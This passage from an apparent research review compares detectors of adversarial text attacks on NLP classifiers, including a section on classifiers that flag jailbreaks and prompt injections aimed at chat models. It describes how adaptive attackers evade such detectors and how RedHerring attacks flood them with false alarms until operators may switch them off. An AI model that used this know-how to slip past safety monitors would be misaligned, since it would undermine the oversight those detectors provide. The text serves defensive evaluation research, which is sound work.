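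Using mean AUROC as the measure also reverses the result. Over the same three attacks, it is 0.851 for RDE and 0.735 for FGWS. A likely reason is that FGWS resembles detector A. It replaces only rare words, so it gives any text without them a score of zero, altered or not. Once FGWS has caught the attacks that use rare words, lowering the threshold further helps it little more than guessing would. This hardly matters to an operator who will never accept an FPR above 10%, so RDE's mean AUROC is not a good reason to prefer it, and its better worst case is a stronger reason.

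Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, define both ways of combining results. If P(D, a) is the performance of detector D under attack a, and 𝒜 is the set of all attacks on text, then

Acc(D) = E over a in 𝒜 of P(D, a), and Gen(D) = min over a in 𝒜 of P(D, a).

Acc is the expected performance, and Gen (generalizability) is the worst-case performance. In their paper, D is a classifier that detects harmful posts rather than alterations, but the definitions work equally well if P is the TPR at a fixed FPR. They argue that a good average is not enough, because an attacker can look for the attack that a detector handles worst and use only that one.

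Neither quantity can be measured exactly. The expected value depends on how common each attack is, and the minimum covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Chai and colleagues call the full set of attacks intractable. RDE's 48.0% is therefore only an upper limit on its true worst case on SST-2. Testing another attack could lower the minimum but never raise it, so a detector tested on nine attacks will tend to have a lower minimum than an equally good one tested on three. Worst cases are comparable only between detectors tested on the same attacks.

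A stricter measure takes the worst case on each text. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) attacks each image in several ways and counts it as detected only if the detector catches every version that fools the classifier. This can give a much lower score than the worst single attack. Suppose three attacks each fool the classifier on every text, and a detector catches 90% of the texts from each attack, with independent misses. It would catch all three versions of only about 73% of the texts (0.9³). The lower figure matters if an attacker can submit several versions of the same text and needs only one to get through.

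In one group of tests, Granese and colleagues varied the objective that the attack tries to maximise. The detector feature squeezing had an AUROC of about 0.93 with three of the objectives and 0.735 with the fourth. Averaging the four gives 0.880, which largely hides the weakness, while the AUROC with all four at once was 0.754. This is slightly higher than the result for the fourth alone because an image on which the fourth attack fails is left out of that attack's own test but stays in the combined one if another attack succeeds.

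## How detectors rank on each attack and on attacks they were not trained on

A detector's results on individual attacks show which traces it relies on, and so help predict how well it will detect attacks its developers never tried.

### RDE, FGWS and perplexity on four attacks

Yoo and colleagues compared four detectors across four datasets, four attacks and two victim models. They covered 30 of the 32 combinations, leaving out TF-adjusted on SST-2 because it fooled the two victims on too few sentences to test. RDE, which measures how far a text's vector lies from those of the training texts, had the highest AUROC in 29 combinations. The exception was PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, where FGWS scored 0.867 and RDE 0.866, a difference well within the margin of error.

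The contest is closer at a fixed FPR. These are the TPRs at an FPR of 10% with BERT as the victim, averaged over IMDB, AG News and Yelp:

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | 96.8% | 89.7% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| FGWS | 83.9% | 89.4% | 62.9% | 72.0% |
| Plain Gaussian | 68.5% | 62.6% | 65.6% | 65.9% |
| Perplexity | 54.9% | 48.3% | 24.8% | 24.5% |

FGWS, which replaces rare words with common ones, performs almost as well as RDE on PWWS but much worse on BAE and TF-adjusted. It has a higher TPR than RDE in five of the 30 combinations, all of them PWWS attacks.

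The traces that the attacks leave explain most of this pattern. PWWS often inserts rare words, and both it and FGWS take synonyms from WordNet. Because WordNet synonymy is symmetric, FGWS's candidate replacements usually include the word that PWWS removed. BAE and TF-adjusted choose subtler substitutes, which need not be rare, so FGWS often does not replace them. Perplexity-based detection also misses many of these substitutes because they rarely read oddly.

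RDE does not examine individual words, so its performance does not drop on BAE or TF-adjusted. Its weakest results are on PWWS, perhaps because PWWS inserts the most damaging synonym at each position and can push texts well past the decision boundary, while TextFooler and BAE often stop close to it. Yin and colleagues found that RDE often misses texts that the victim misclassifies with high confidence, which fits this explanation. Comparing the victim's confidence on texts from PWWS and TextFooler would test it.

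Yoo and colleagues also tested RDE on 3,000 texts from Pruthi and colleagues' typo attack. RDE's AUROC was between 0.909 and 0.929 on IMDB and AG News, compared with 0.550 to 0.713 for perplexity. The plain Gaussian came within about 0.01 of RDE when the attack targeted BERT, so RDE's refinements matter less there.

### GPS, TextShield and loss sharpness

Tuck and Verma compared their detector, GPS, with TextShield and with the loss-sharpness detector by Zheng and colleagues. GPS masks words and measures how much the victim model's internal vectors shift. They tested the detectors in 18 settings, combining three datasets, three attacks and two victim models. The table gives each detector's average accuracy on each attack and the number of settings in which it came first. The GPS figures are for the version that uses gradients to choose which words to mask.

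| Attack | GPS | TextShield | Loss sharpness | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 92.9% | 85.4% | 84.9% | GPS 6 |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 86.1% | 87.0% | GPS 3, TextShield 1, sharpness 1, one tie |
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 81.0% | 85.1% | Sharpness 4, TextShield 2 |

GPS won every setting with typos and none with BERT-Attack. Each test used 1,000 texts, which gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, so some of the wins mean little. TextShield's two wins on BERT-Attack were by 0.1 points each, while the sharpness detector's four wins, all on IMDB and Yelp, were by 2.8 to 7.4 points. Tuck and Verma say that GPS achieves more than 85% accuracy. Its average over the 18 settings was 88.5%, but it fell below 85% in five of the six BERT-Attack settings.

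GPS's lead on typos was largest on IMDB, where it reached 95.8% and 96.8% with the two victim models and neither rival exceeded 86%. Finding the misspelt words contributed little to this, since GPS still reached 93.6% and 92.9% when it masked random words instead.

The results for TextShield need more caution because they come from Tuck and Verma's reimplementation, which was 75.6% to 91.7% accurate against TextFooler. Shen and colleagues, who designed TextShield, report F1 scores of 95.1% to 97.5% for the same attack on the same three datasets. They used a different measure and a different victim model, BERT. But their detector had not trained on TextFooler, whereas the reimplementation apparently had, which made its task easier. Tuck and Verma's results may well understate what TextShield can do.

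Tuck and Verma chose TextShield and the sharpness detector for comparison because earlier papers had found these two better than older methods. They did not run RDE, FGWS or WDR. Ranking detectors by combining results from separate papers is unreliable when each comparison uses different texts and victim models. If GPS beats TextShield on one test set and TextShield beats WDR on another, GPS could still lose to WDR.

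### RTD-Guard

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other detectors. RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA's discriminator to find words that look like replacements, masks them and measures how much the victim model's confidence changes. The tests covered four attacks on IMDB, AG News and Yelp, with BERT as the victim. RTD-Guard had the best or joint best TPR, F1 and AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset. The exception was TF-adjusted on IMDB, where RDE caught 98.7% of the adversarial texts and RTD-Guard caught 96.3%.

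The average TPRs at an FPR of 10% for the four strongest detectors were:

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| WDR | 97.4% | 93.7% | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| GradMask | 96.6% | 92.3% | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| RDE | 96.1% | 87.2% | 91.0% | 94.3% |

RTD-Guard gains most on PWWS and BAE. BAE's fluent replacements evade frequency and perplexity checks, but they resemble the ones that ELECTRA's discriminator was trained to detect. The discriminator's size also affects detection. On AG News, the smallest discriminator caught 90.9% of BAE's texts and the largest caught 98.1%.

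Several of RDE's figures are lower than those Yoo and colleagues published. For PWWS on Yelp, for example, RDE's TPR was 83.8% in the new tests and 92.7% in the original ones. With the original RDE figures, RTD-Guard would still lead in the same 11 combinations, except for a tie on AUROC for TF-adjusted on AG News.

Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard on SST-2, where RDE caught only 48% to 66% of attacks on BERT. RTD-Guard masks five tokens, nearly a third of a typical SST-2 sentence, which could easily change the label of a clean sentence. They also did not test typos or paraphrases, so they showed RTD-Guard's lead only on word replacement in longer texts.

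### Training on one attack and testing on another

RDE and RTD-Guard do not train on adversarial texts, but GPS, WDR and TextShield do, and they may learn signs that are peculiar to the attack in their training data. Tuck and Verma tested this by training GPS on one attack against IMDB and Yelp reviews and testing it on another. These are the F1 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack |
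|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.649 |
| TextFooler | 0.915 | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.844 |

The F1 of the detector trained on DeepWordBug falls from 0.943 on typos to 0.649 on BERT-Attack. If this F1 refers to adversarial texts, 0.649 is slightly worse than flagging everything, which gives 0.667 on a balanced test set. A detector trained on BERT-Attack scores 0.862 on typos, higher than its score on BERT-Attack.

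Scores along a row reflect both the mismatch between training and test attacks and the fact that BERT-Attack is harder for GPS even after training on it. Comparing scores down a column isolates the effect of training on the wrong attack. On BERT-Attack, the detector trained on typos scores 0.195 less than the one trained on BERT-Attack, so the mismatch accounts for about two thirds of the typo-trained detector's 0.294 drop from typos to BERT-Attack. On typos, training on BERT-Attack instead of DeepWordBug also lowers the score, by 0.081.

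Tuck and Verma attribute the drop to differences in attack strength. Citing their detection results, they call DeepWordBug the weakest of the three attacks and argue that transfer from a weaker attack to a stronger one is inherently limited. By that standard TextFooler is the middle attack, so transfer from DeepWordBug to TextFooler, or from TextFooler to BERT-Attack, should also bring large losses, but the losses are only 0.029 and 0.005. The two largest losses both occur between DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, one in each direction.

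The similarity between the attacks explains these results better than their strength does. DeepWordBug produces misspellings, which tokenisers split into fragments. TextFooler replaces whole words but often picks rare ones, which tokenisers also split. BERT-Attack mostly inserts words that suit the context. GPS adds up the gradient over all the tokens in a word, so a word split into several tokens tends to get a high importance value. A detector trained only on typos could learn to rely on that. Repeating the test without the importance values would show whether the detector does.

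How hard an attack is to detect also depends on the detector. The sharpness detector did about as well on BERT-Attack (F1 of 0.839) as on DeepWordBug (0.836) and TextFooler (0.829). Shen and colleagues found TextFooler easier to detect than two genetic attacks that they consider much weaker, and concluded that an attack's power does not make it harder to detect. For LAROUSSE, typos were harder to detect than most word replacements.

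The sharpness detector lost almost nothing when the attack changed, but it uses a fixed threshold and has no training to transfer, so its score on each attack was the same whichever attack came first. Changing the dataset lowered its score much more. A threshold from Yelp gave an F1 of 0.755 on IMDB, compared with 0.886 for IMDB's own threshold. Resetting the threshold on clean texts from the new dataset could avoid much of this loss. GPS lost only 0.024 to 0.028 when it moved between the two datasets, and 0.006 to 0.025 when it moved between RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

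### WDR beyond its training attack

WDR hides each word in turn and records how the victim model's output changes. Mosca and colleagues trained it only on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, then tested it on other attacks without retraining. All the texts in this table are from IMDB. IGA is an improved version of the genetic attack.

| Tested on | WDR, F1 | WDR, recall | FGWS, F1 |
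|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 92.1% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% | 86.0% |
| IGA | 88.5% | 95.5% | 83.8% |
| BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% | 65.6% |

WDR caught a larger share of the altered texts from each attack it was not trained on than from PWWS, so its lower F1 on IGA and BAE must come from false alarms. The BAE figures imply that it flagged at least a fifth of the clean texts, compared with about a tenth in the PWWS test. Mosca and colleagues build their datasets by pairing original texts with altered versions. Because BAE succeeds less often than PWWS, the originals in the BAE test may be ones that the victim model was already close to misclassifying, and WDR could flag these even before any attack.

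Changing the text or the victim model often lowered F1 more than changing the attack did. On PWWS attacks, the same detector's F1 was 74.1% on short film reviews, and about 84% on IMDB when the victim was one of two older types of network. Moving to AG News did not change its F1 on PWWS attacks (93.1%), but F1 fell to 81.0% when the attack also changed to BAE. Training the detector on AG News instead raised its F1 on those BAE attacks to 86.4%.

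All four attacks replace words and search for the ones that change the victim's answer. WDR measures how strongly the answer depends on single words, so it is not surprising that it transfers well among these attacks.

### Withholding one attack at a time

An operator who trains a detector would normally use every attack available, not just one. Leave-one-attack-out testing imitates this. If there are k attacks, researchers train k detectors, each on all the attacks except one, and test each detector on the attack it has not seen. In symbols, the result for attack aᵢ is

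P(D₋ᵢ, aᵢ),

where D₋ᵢ is the detector trained without aᵢ and P is its performance. This is usually a kinder test than training on a single attack. If GPS had trained on both DeepWordBug and TextFooler, for example, it would probably have scored much closer to 0.839 than to 0.649 on BERT-Attack.

Shen and colleagues tested TextShield in this way on PWWS, TextFooler, the genetic attack and IGA. Its F1 ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% over three datasets. But when they withheld the genetic attack, they still trained on IGA, its close relative, and on TextFooler, which uses the same kind of word vectors. PWWS is the fairest test of the four because it takes its synonyms from WordNet, and TextShield averaged 92.2% on it. Withholding whole families of attack would better show how a detector handles new attacks.

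Shen and colleagues came closer to that in an additional experiment. They tried TextShield on VIPER, which swaps in look-alike characters, and on two attacks they class as sentence-level: PAWS, which scrambles word order, and T3, which generates altered sentences with a neural network. The table gives F1 scores averaged over AG News, IMDB and Yelp.

| Detector | Four word attacks | VIPER | PAWS | T3 |
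|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextShield | 92.9% | 85.0% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| WDR | 89.8% | 80.8% | 75.3% | 74.2% |
| FGWS | 82.6% | 74.2% | 68.1% | 66.3% |

All three detectors lose 8 to 9 points on VIPER and 12 to 16 on the sentence attacks. TextShield's results on PAWS and T3 correspond to missing about a fifth of the adversarial texts and flagging about a fifth of the clean ones. On T3, FGWS's F1 is no higher than it would be if it flagged every text. FGWS also struggles with VIPER, probably because WordNet has no entry for a word containing an odd character, so FGWS can identify the word as rare but often has nothing to replace it with.

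The detectors rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps in the first column are less certain than they look because Shen and colleagues took those results for WDR and FGWS from earlier papers instead of running the detectors on their own texts.

TextShield did poorly on BERT-Attack's texts even when such texts were in its training data. Shen and colleagues measured how often its combination of detection and repair led to the correct label. On AG News with BERT, the label was correct for 63.0% of BERT-Attack's texts, compared with about 90% for each of the other four attacks.

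### Texts rewritten by language models

In November 2025, Sultana and colleagues tested whole-text perplexity, windowed perplexity and a prompt for spotting tampering on texts that language models had rewritten. The perplexity thresholds flagged at most 1% of clean texts, and none of the three detectors had trained on the attacks. These are the results for Dynamic Deceptor, the more elaborate of the two rewriting pipelines, with GPT-4o as the victim:

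| Task | Caught by whole-text perplexity | Caught by windowed perplexity | Caught by prompt | Clean texts flagged by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Other spam | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Hate speech | 4.4% | 0% | 1.1% | 20.9% |
| Toxic comments | 2.7% | 0% | 4.1% | 26.0% |
| False political claims | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.0% |

Whole-text perplexity did best on Static Deceptor's spam with Llama-3 as the victim, catching 23.2% of one dataset and 15.5% of the other, perhaps because many of those rewrites were short fragments.

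These figures were measured at an FPR of 1%, so they are not comparable with the TPRs in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, which allowed 10%. Most of the tests also had fewer than 100 successful attacks, and apparently as few clean texts. With so few clean texts, an FPR of 1% permits no false alarms, so the threshold depends on the one clean text that the detector rates most suspicious. A larger sample and an FPR of 10% would probably raise the detection rates, but the near-zero figures give little reason to expect good ones.

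Sultana and colleagues also paraphrased the rewritten texts and classified them again. They were testing a defence, but the results also indicate how well a detector would work if it altered the input and checked whether the label changed. With GPT-4o, paraphrasing restored the correct label for 21.6% and 25.2% of Dynamic Deceptor's texts on the two spam datasets, but for only 2.2% on hate speech and 1.4% on toxic comments. Where a rewrite had softened the abuse, there is no reason to expect another paraphrase to change the new label. Language models also tend to tone down abuse when they paraphrase. RTD-Guard would also have trouble with these texts, because a sentence written entirely by a language model may not contain any word that looks out of place.

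### Withholding a whole dataset

Different attacks on the same dataset produce texts that share subjects, style and formatting, so a detector can still rely on these features when researchers withhold one attack from training. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this by withholding every text from one dataset, clean and malicious, and repeating the process for each dataset.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These include harmful requests, prompt injections, and jailbreaks, which are meant to get around a chat model's safety training. The task differs from detecting adversarial texts because a malicious prompt need not be an altered version of another text. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main classifier was a logistic regression on the internal vector that Llama-3.1-8B,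 an open language model, produces at the last token of the user's message.

The AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest, with every dataset appearing in both the training and the test data. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin withheld each dataset in turn. The gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across the four language models in the main tests and was largest for the smallest model.

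The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The drop also depended on the language model in ways that would be hard to predict. The classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a withheld dataset, when it used Llama's vectors, but none when it used Qwen-3.5-2B's.

Part of the measured gap may come from combining scores from different classifiers. Each withheld dataset has its own classifier, but the overall AUROC treats all the scores as if they were on one scale. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely between classifiers. This variation would also matter in practice, since an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the new data.

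One likely cause of the gap is that a classifier can recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so knowing a prompt's source often reveals whether it is malicious. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. However, the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. When Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, so he does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, failed to close the gap.

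Detectors of adversarial text can take similar shortcuts, such as recognising toxicity instead of attacks in TCAB's Wikipedia comments. Withholding those comments would not expose the shortcut if the remaining datasets had the same flaw. Fomin argues that, more generally, withholding a dataset understates the problem when the datasets share a method of construction. The small losses that GPS showed between IMDB and Yelp may understate it too, since both datasets consist of English reviews classified as positive or negative. Training on reviews and testing on news or entailment would be a harder test.

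Researchers could also withhold an attack and a dataset together. With four of each, this takes 16 rounds of training, which is practical for a small classifier such as WDR's decision trees but requires a lot of compute for a detector that retrains a whole language model.

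## Attackers who know which detector is in use

Most attacks used to test detectors ignore the detector. TextFooler, for example, chooses replacement words by their effect on the victim model and stops when the label flips. Other versions of the same text might also have flipped the label, but TextFooler doesn't use the detector's score to choose between them. A detection rate measured on such texts therefore applies only to attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a version that both flips the label and evades detection.

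Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer takes the detector into account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten image detectors they examined by designing an attack for each. They distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training procedure but has no access to the detector itself. A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows its parameters.

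Researchers have mostly tested recent text detectors against zero-knowledge attackers, who do not know that a detector is in use. Tuck and Verma tested GPS on three fixed attacks. Zhu and colleagues call RTD-Guard "future-proof", but they tested it on four fixed attacks and assumed an attacker who queries only the victim model. RTD-Guard's ELECTRA discriminator is public, so an attacker who knows that an operator uses RTD-Guard can run the same discriminator. GPS would be harder to copy because it includes a classifier that the operator trains. Neither paper measures how much knowing the detector would help an attacker.

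### Pushing a text further into the wrong class

RDE flags texts whose vectors lie far from those of the predicted class's training texts. An attacker who knows this can keep altering a text after the label flips, until it resembles a typical member of the wrong class. Yoo and colleagues tested this on IMDB by letting TextFooler and PWWS continue until the victim's confidence in the wrong label exceeded 90%. The attacks did not query RDE or use its parameters. The table gives each detector's AUROC on the ordinary and stronger attacks.

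| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | 0.977 → 0.947 | 0.986 → 0.929 | 0.952 → 0.924 | 0.972 → 0.920 |
| Plain Gaussian | 0.945 → 0.930 | 0.940 → 0.904 | 0.924 → 0.907 | 0.933 → 0.901 |
| FGWS | 0.871 → 0.879 | 0.880 → 0.905 | 0.908 → 0.922 | 0.936 → 0.953 |
| Perplexity | 0.769 → 0.790 | 0.784 → 0.844 | 0.717 → 0.737 | 0.761 → 0.817 |

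The drops for RDE are small in absolute terms but large relative to its original error. With TextFooler and RoBERTa, the share of pairs in which RDE scored the clean text as more suspicious than the adversarial one rose from 1.4% to 7.1%. The ranking also changed on PWWS with RoBERTa, where RDE was ahead of FGWS on the ordinary attack but behind it on the stronger one.

FGWS and perplexity improved because the stronger attack changes more words, which gives them more rare or unlikely words to detect. The stronger attack also needs more queries. TextFooler's average against RoBERTa rose from 625 to 786 queries per text.

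Yoo and colleagues then tried to repair RDE by fine-tuning the victim on 80 adversarial texts from the ordinary attack. The fine-tuning made the victim as uncertain as possible about these texts, which should move their vectors away from both classes. RDE's AUROC on the stronger attacks rose to between 0.942 and 0.956, recovering 28% to 64% of the loss. RoBERTa's accuracy on clean text hardly changed. However, the repair requires adversarial texts, and one of RDE's main attractions is that it otherwise needs none. Yoo and colleagues do not report an attack designed against the repaired detector.

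Yoo and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access could easily evade RDE by targeting its score directly. They approximated such an attacker by raising the victim model's confidence in the wrong label to 99%. The resulting texts evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals, so a person or another kind of detector might notice them. This was a fairly mild adaptive test, because an attacker could make such texts without knowing anything about RDE. Yin and colleagues made their far-boundary texts in much the same way.

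An attacker who targeted RDE's score would not need to make the victim model so confident, and might evade RDE with fewer changes. The experiment therefore does not show that evading RDE always makes the text conspicuous.

An attacker may not need the operator's data either. Like RDE, one of the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated compares an input's internal vector with those of training examples. On images of handwritten digits, an attacker who estimated the detector's score from a separate 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access. Text may be harder to attack because words cannot change by tiny amounts, but the result suggests keeping the training texts secret would give RDE little protection.

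### Scores that have no useful gradient

Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE is protected against gradient-based attacks because its score is not differentiable. The score changes only when a text's vector crosses one of the detector's random cuts, so an attack like HotFlip cannot use it directly.

But many text attacks, including TextFooler and PWWS, need only a model's outputs, and the same kind of search works with any score an attacker can query, whether or not it is differentiable. Replacing a whole word should also move the vector much further than the tiny steps a gradient describes, so the vector would often cross some cuts and the score would change.

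The nine attacks in STAKEOUT cannot test the claim because none of them takes LAROUSSE's score into account.

Work on images suggests that the lack of a gradient can make an attack harder but still possible. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) presents a detector that compares a classifier's output for an image with its output for simplified copies. Some of the simplifications have no useful gradient, so an adaptive attack had to restart several times from random points, which made it slower and less predictable. When the attack could change any pixel by any amount, it reached a chosen wrong label for 44% of handwritten digits in one test and 24% in another. When the size of the changes was kept within a commonly used limit, it never succeeded in either test.

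However, a failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is safe, because a better attack may succeed. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that, like ADDMU, randomly switches off parts of the network. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images from their first adaptive attack. When they changed the quantity that the attack optimised, it succeeded 98% of the time.

LAROUSSE may get more protection from limits on what an attacker can see. It uses the victim's internal vectors and training texts, so an attacker who can only query the victim would have to build a substitute. An operator can also keep the detector's score private. Both limits would protect a differentiable detector such as RDE just as well.

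### Attacks designed to cause false alarms

An attacker may also want the detector to raise an alarm. *RedHerring Attack* describes a hypothetical website that sends flagged posts to human moderators. The attack alters a text so that the detector flags it while the classifier still labels it correctly. If this happens often, the moderators waste time and may stop trusting the detector, and the operator may switch it off.

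The attack adds words to a text and can query both the classifier and the detector for labels and confidence scores. The tests covered three detectors (WDR, FGWS and UAPAD) and four datasets (AG News, IMDB, SST-2 and another set of short film reviews), using three classifiers on each dataset. Detection accuracy here means the share of texts that the detector does not flag. The table shows averages over the twelve pairs of dataset and classifier.

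| Detector | Unaltered texts flagged | RedHerring texts flagged | Fall in detection accuracy | Rise in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 24.5% | 63.2% | 38.7 points | 3.0 points |
| FGWS | 17.3% | 79.6% | 62.3 points | 7.8 points |
| UAPAD | 23.4% | 62.4% | 39.0 points | 7.7 points |

These drops come from the paper's main results, and its abstract, introduction and conclusion give slightly different figures. A separate table labeled "false positive rates" mostly repeats the drops in accuracy, so it understates how many texts the detectors flagged.

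WDR was much more vulnerable on short texts. Its accuracy fell by about 54 points on the two sets of short reviews but by 20 on IMDB, where one added word makes less difference. FGWS showed no such pattern, and its accuracy fell most on IMDB, by 71 points.

The detectors already flagged many unaltered texts, which may have made them easier to trigger. FGWS, for example, flagged a text if the classifier's confidence fell by more than five percentage points. With a higher threshold, the attack would probably have triggered it less often. One of the twelve classifiers was only 55.7% accurate on SST-2, where guessing would give about 50%, so its results mean little.

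Someone altered these texts, so the alarms are false only if the detector is meant to find texts that fool the classifier rather than all altered texts. The effect on a moderator is much the same either way, because the flagged post needs no correction.

In one study, three people saw each text with the classifier's and detector's labels and judged whether an attacker had modified it to fool the classifier. The majority agreed with the detector on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of PWWS texts and 87% of unaltered texts. The readers often disagreed with one another, and there were only 40 texts of each kind, but the low agreement on RedHerring texts fits the idea that the attack makes a detector look unreliable.

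The paper also proposes a confidence check, which cancels an alarm if the classifier's confidence exceeds a set threshold. On AG News, a threshold of 0.9 raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered the share of PWWS texts that FGWS caught from 96.8% to 88.9%. The results for WDR were similar but slightly weaker.

The check relies on attacks leaving the classifier with low confidence, but an attacker can avoid this. The stronger attack by Yoo and colleagues continues until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label. A check with a 90% threshold would therefore cancel every alarm raised on texts from successful attacks of this kind.

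Retraining the detector helped less, but the test was more realistic because it ran the attack again on the retrained detector. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts from the short film reviews raised its accuracy under a new RedHerring attack from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa and from 2.8% to 11.6% with ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

### What an adaptive test should disclose

An adaptive test is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew, how many queries the attack made and whether anyone checked the meaning of the texts. Existing tests differ on all three:

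| Test | Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Queries | Check on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAKEOUT | None | About 800 per text, to the victim only | Constraints built into each attack |
| Stronger attack by Yoo and colleagues | How it works in general | 786 per text for TextFooler on RoBERTa, to the victim only | Automatic, for the strongest version |
| RedHerring | Labels and confidence scores | No count given, but a one-hour time limit | Automatic similarity score |

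RedHerring's attacker can see the detector's confidence. A person posting to a website might learn that a moderator had reviewed a post, but would rarely see that confidence. Testing the attack with only the detector's yes-or-no answer, or with no answer at all, would show how much its success depends on this access.

Some attacks would need so many queries that they would be too slow or too easy to notice. WDR runs the victim once for every word, so 500 queries to WDR about a typical IMDB review would require about 80,000 runs of the victim. An operator could also limit how often each user can submit a text. Researchers should therefore count queries to the victim and the detector separately, and allow an ordinary attack the same total number of queries for comparison.

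Checking that an altered text keeps its original meaning prevents an attack from succeeding by changing the correct label. RedHerring's texts scored at least 90 out of 100 for similarity to the originals on three datasets but only about 80 on SST-2. The human readers judged whether an attack had occurred, not whether the meaning had changed. One of the paper's examples changes "somewhat flawed" to "somewhat heavily flawed", which is still critical but has a slightly different meaning.

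For attacks meant to evade a detector, the most useful figure would be the share of attempted texts that fool the victim, pass the detector and keep their original label. Researchers should set the detector's threshold on clean text before the attack begins. Suppose an attack changes the victim's prediction on 80 of 100 texts, the detector passes 40 of those, and human readers give 20 of the 40 their original label. The attack evades the detector on half of the texts that fool the victim, but only 20 of the 100 attempts meet all three conditions.
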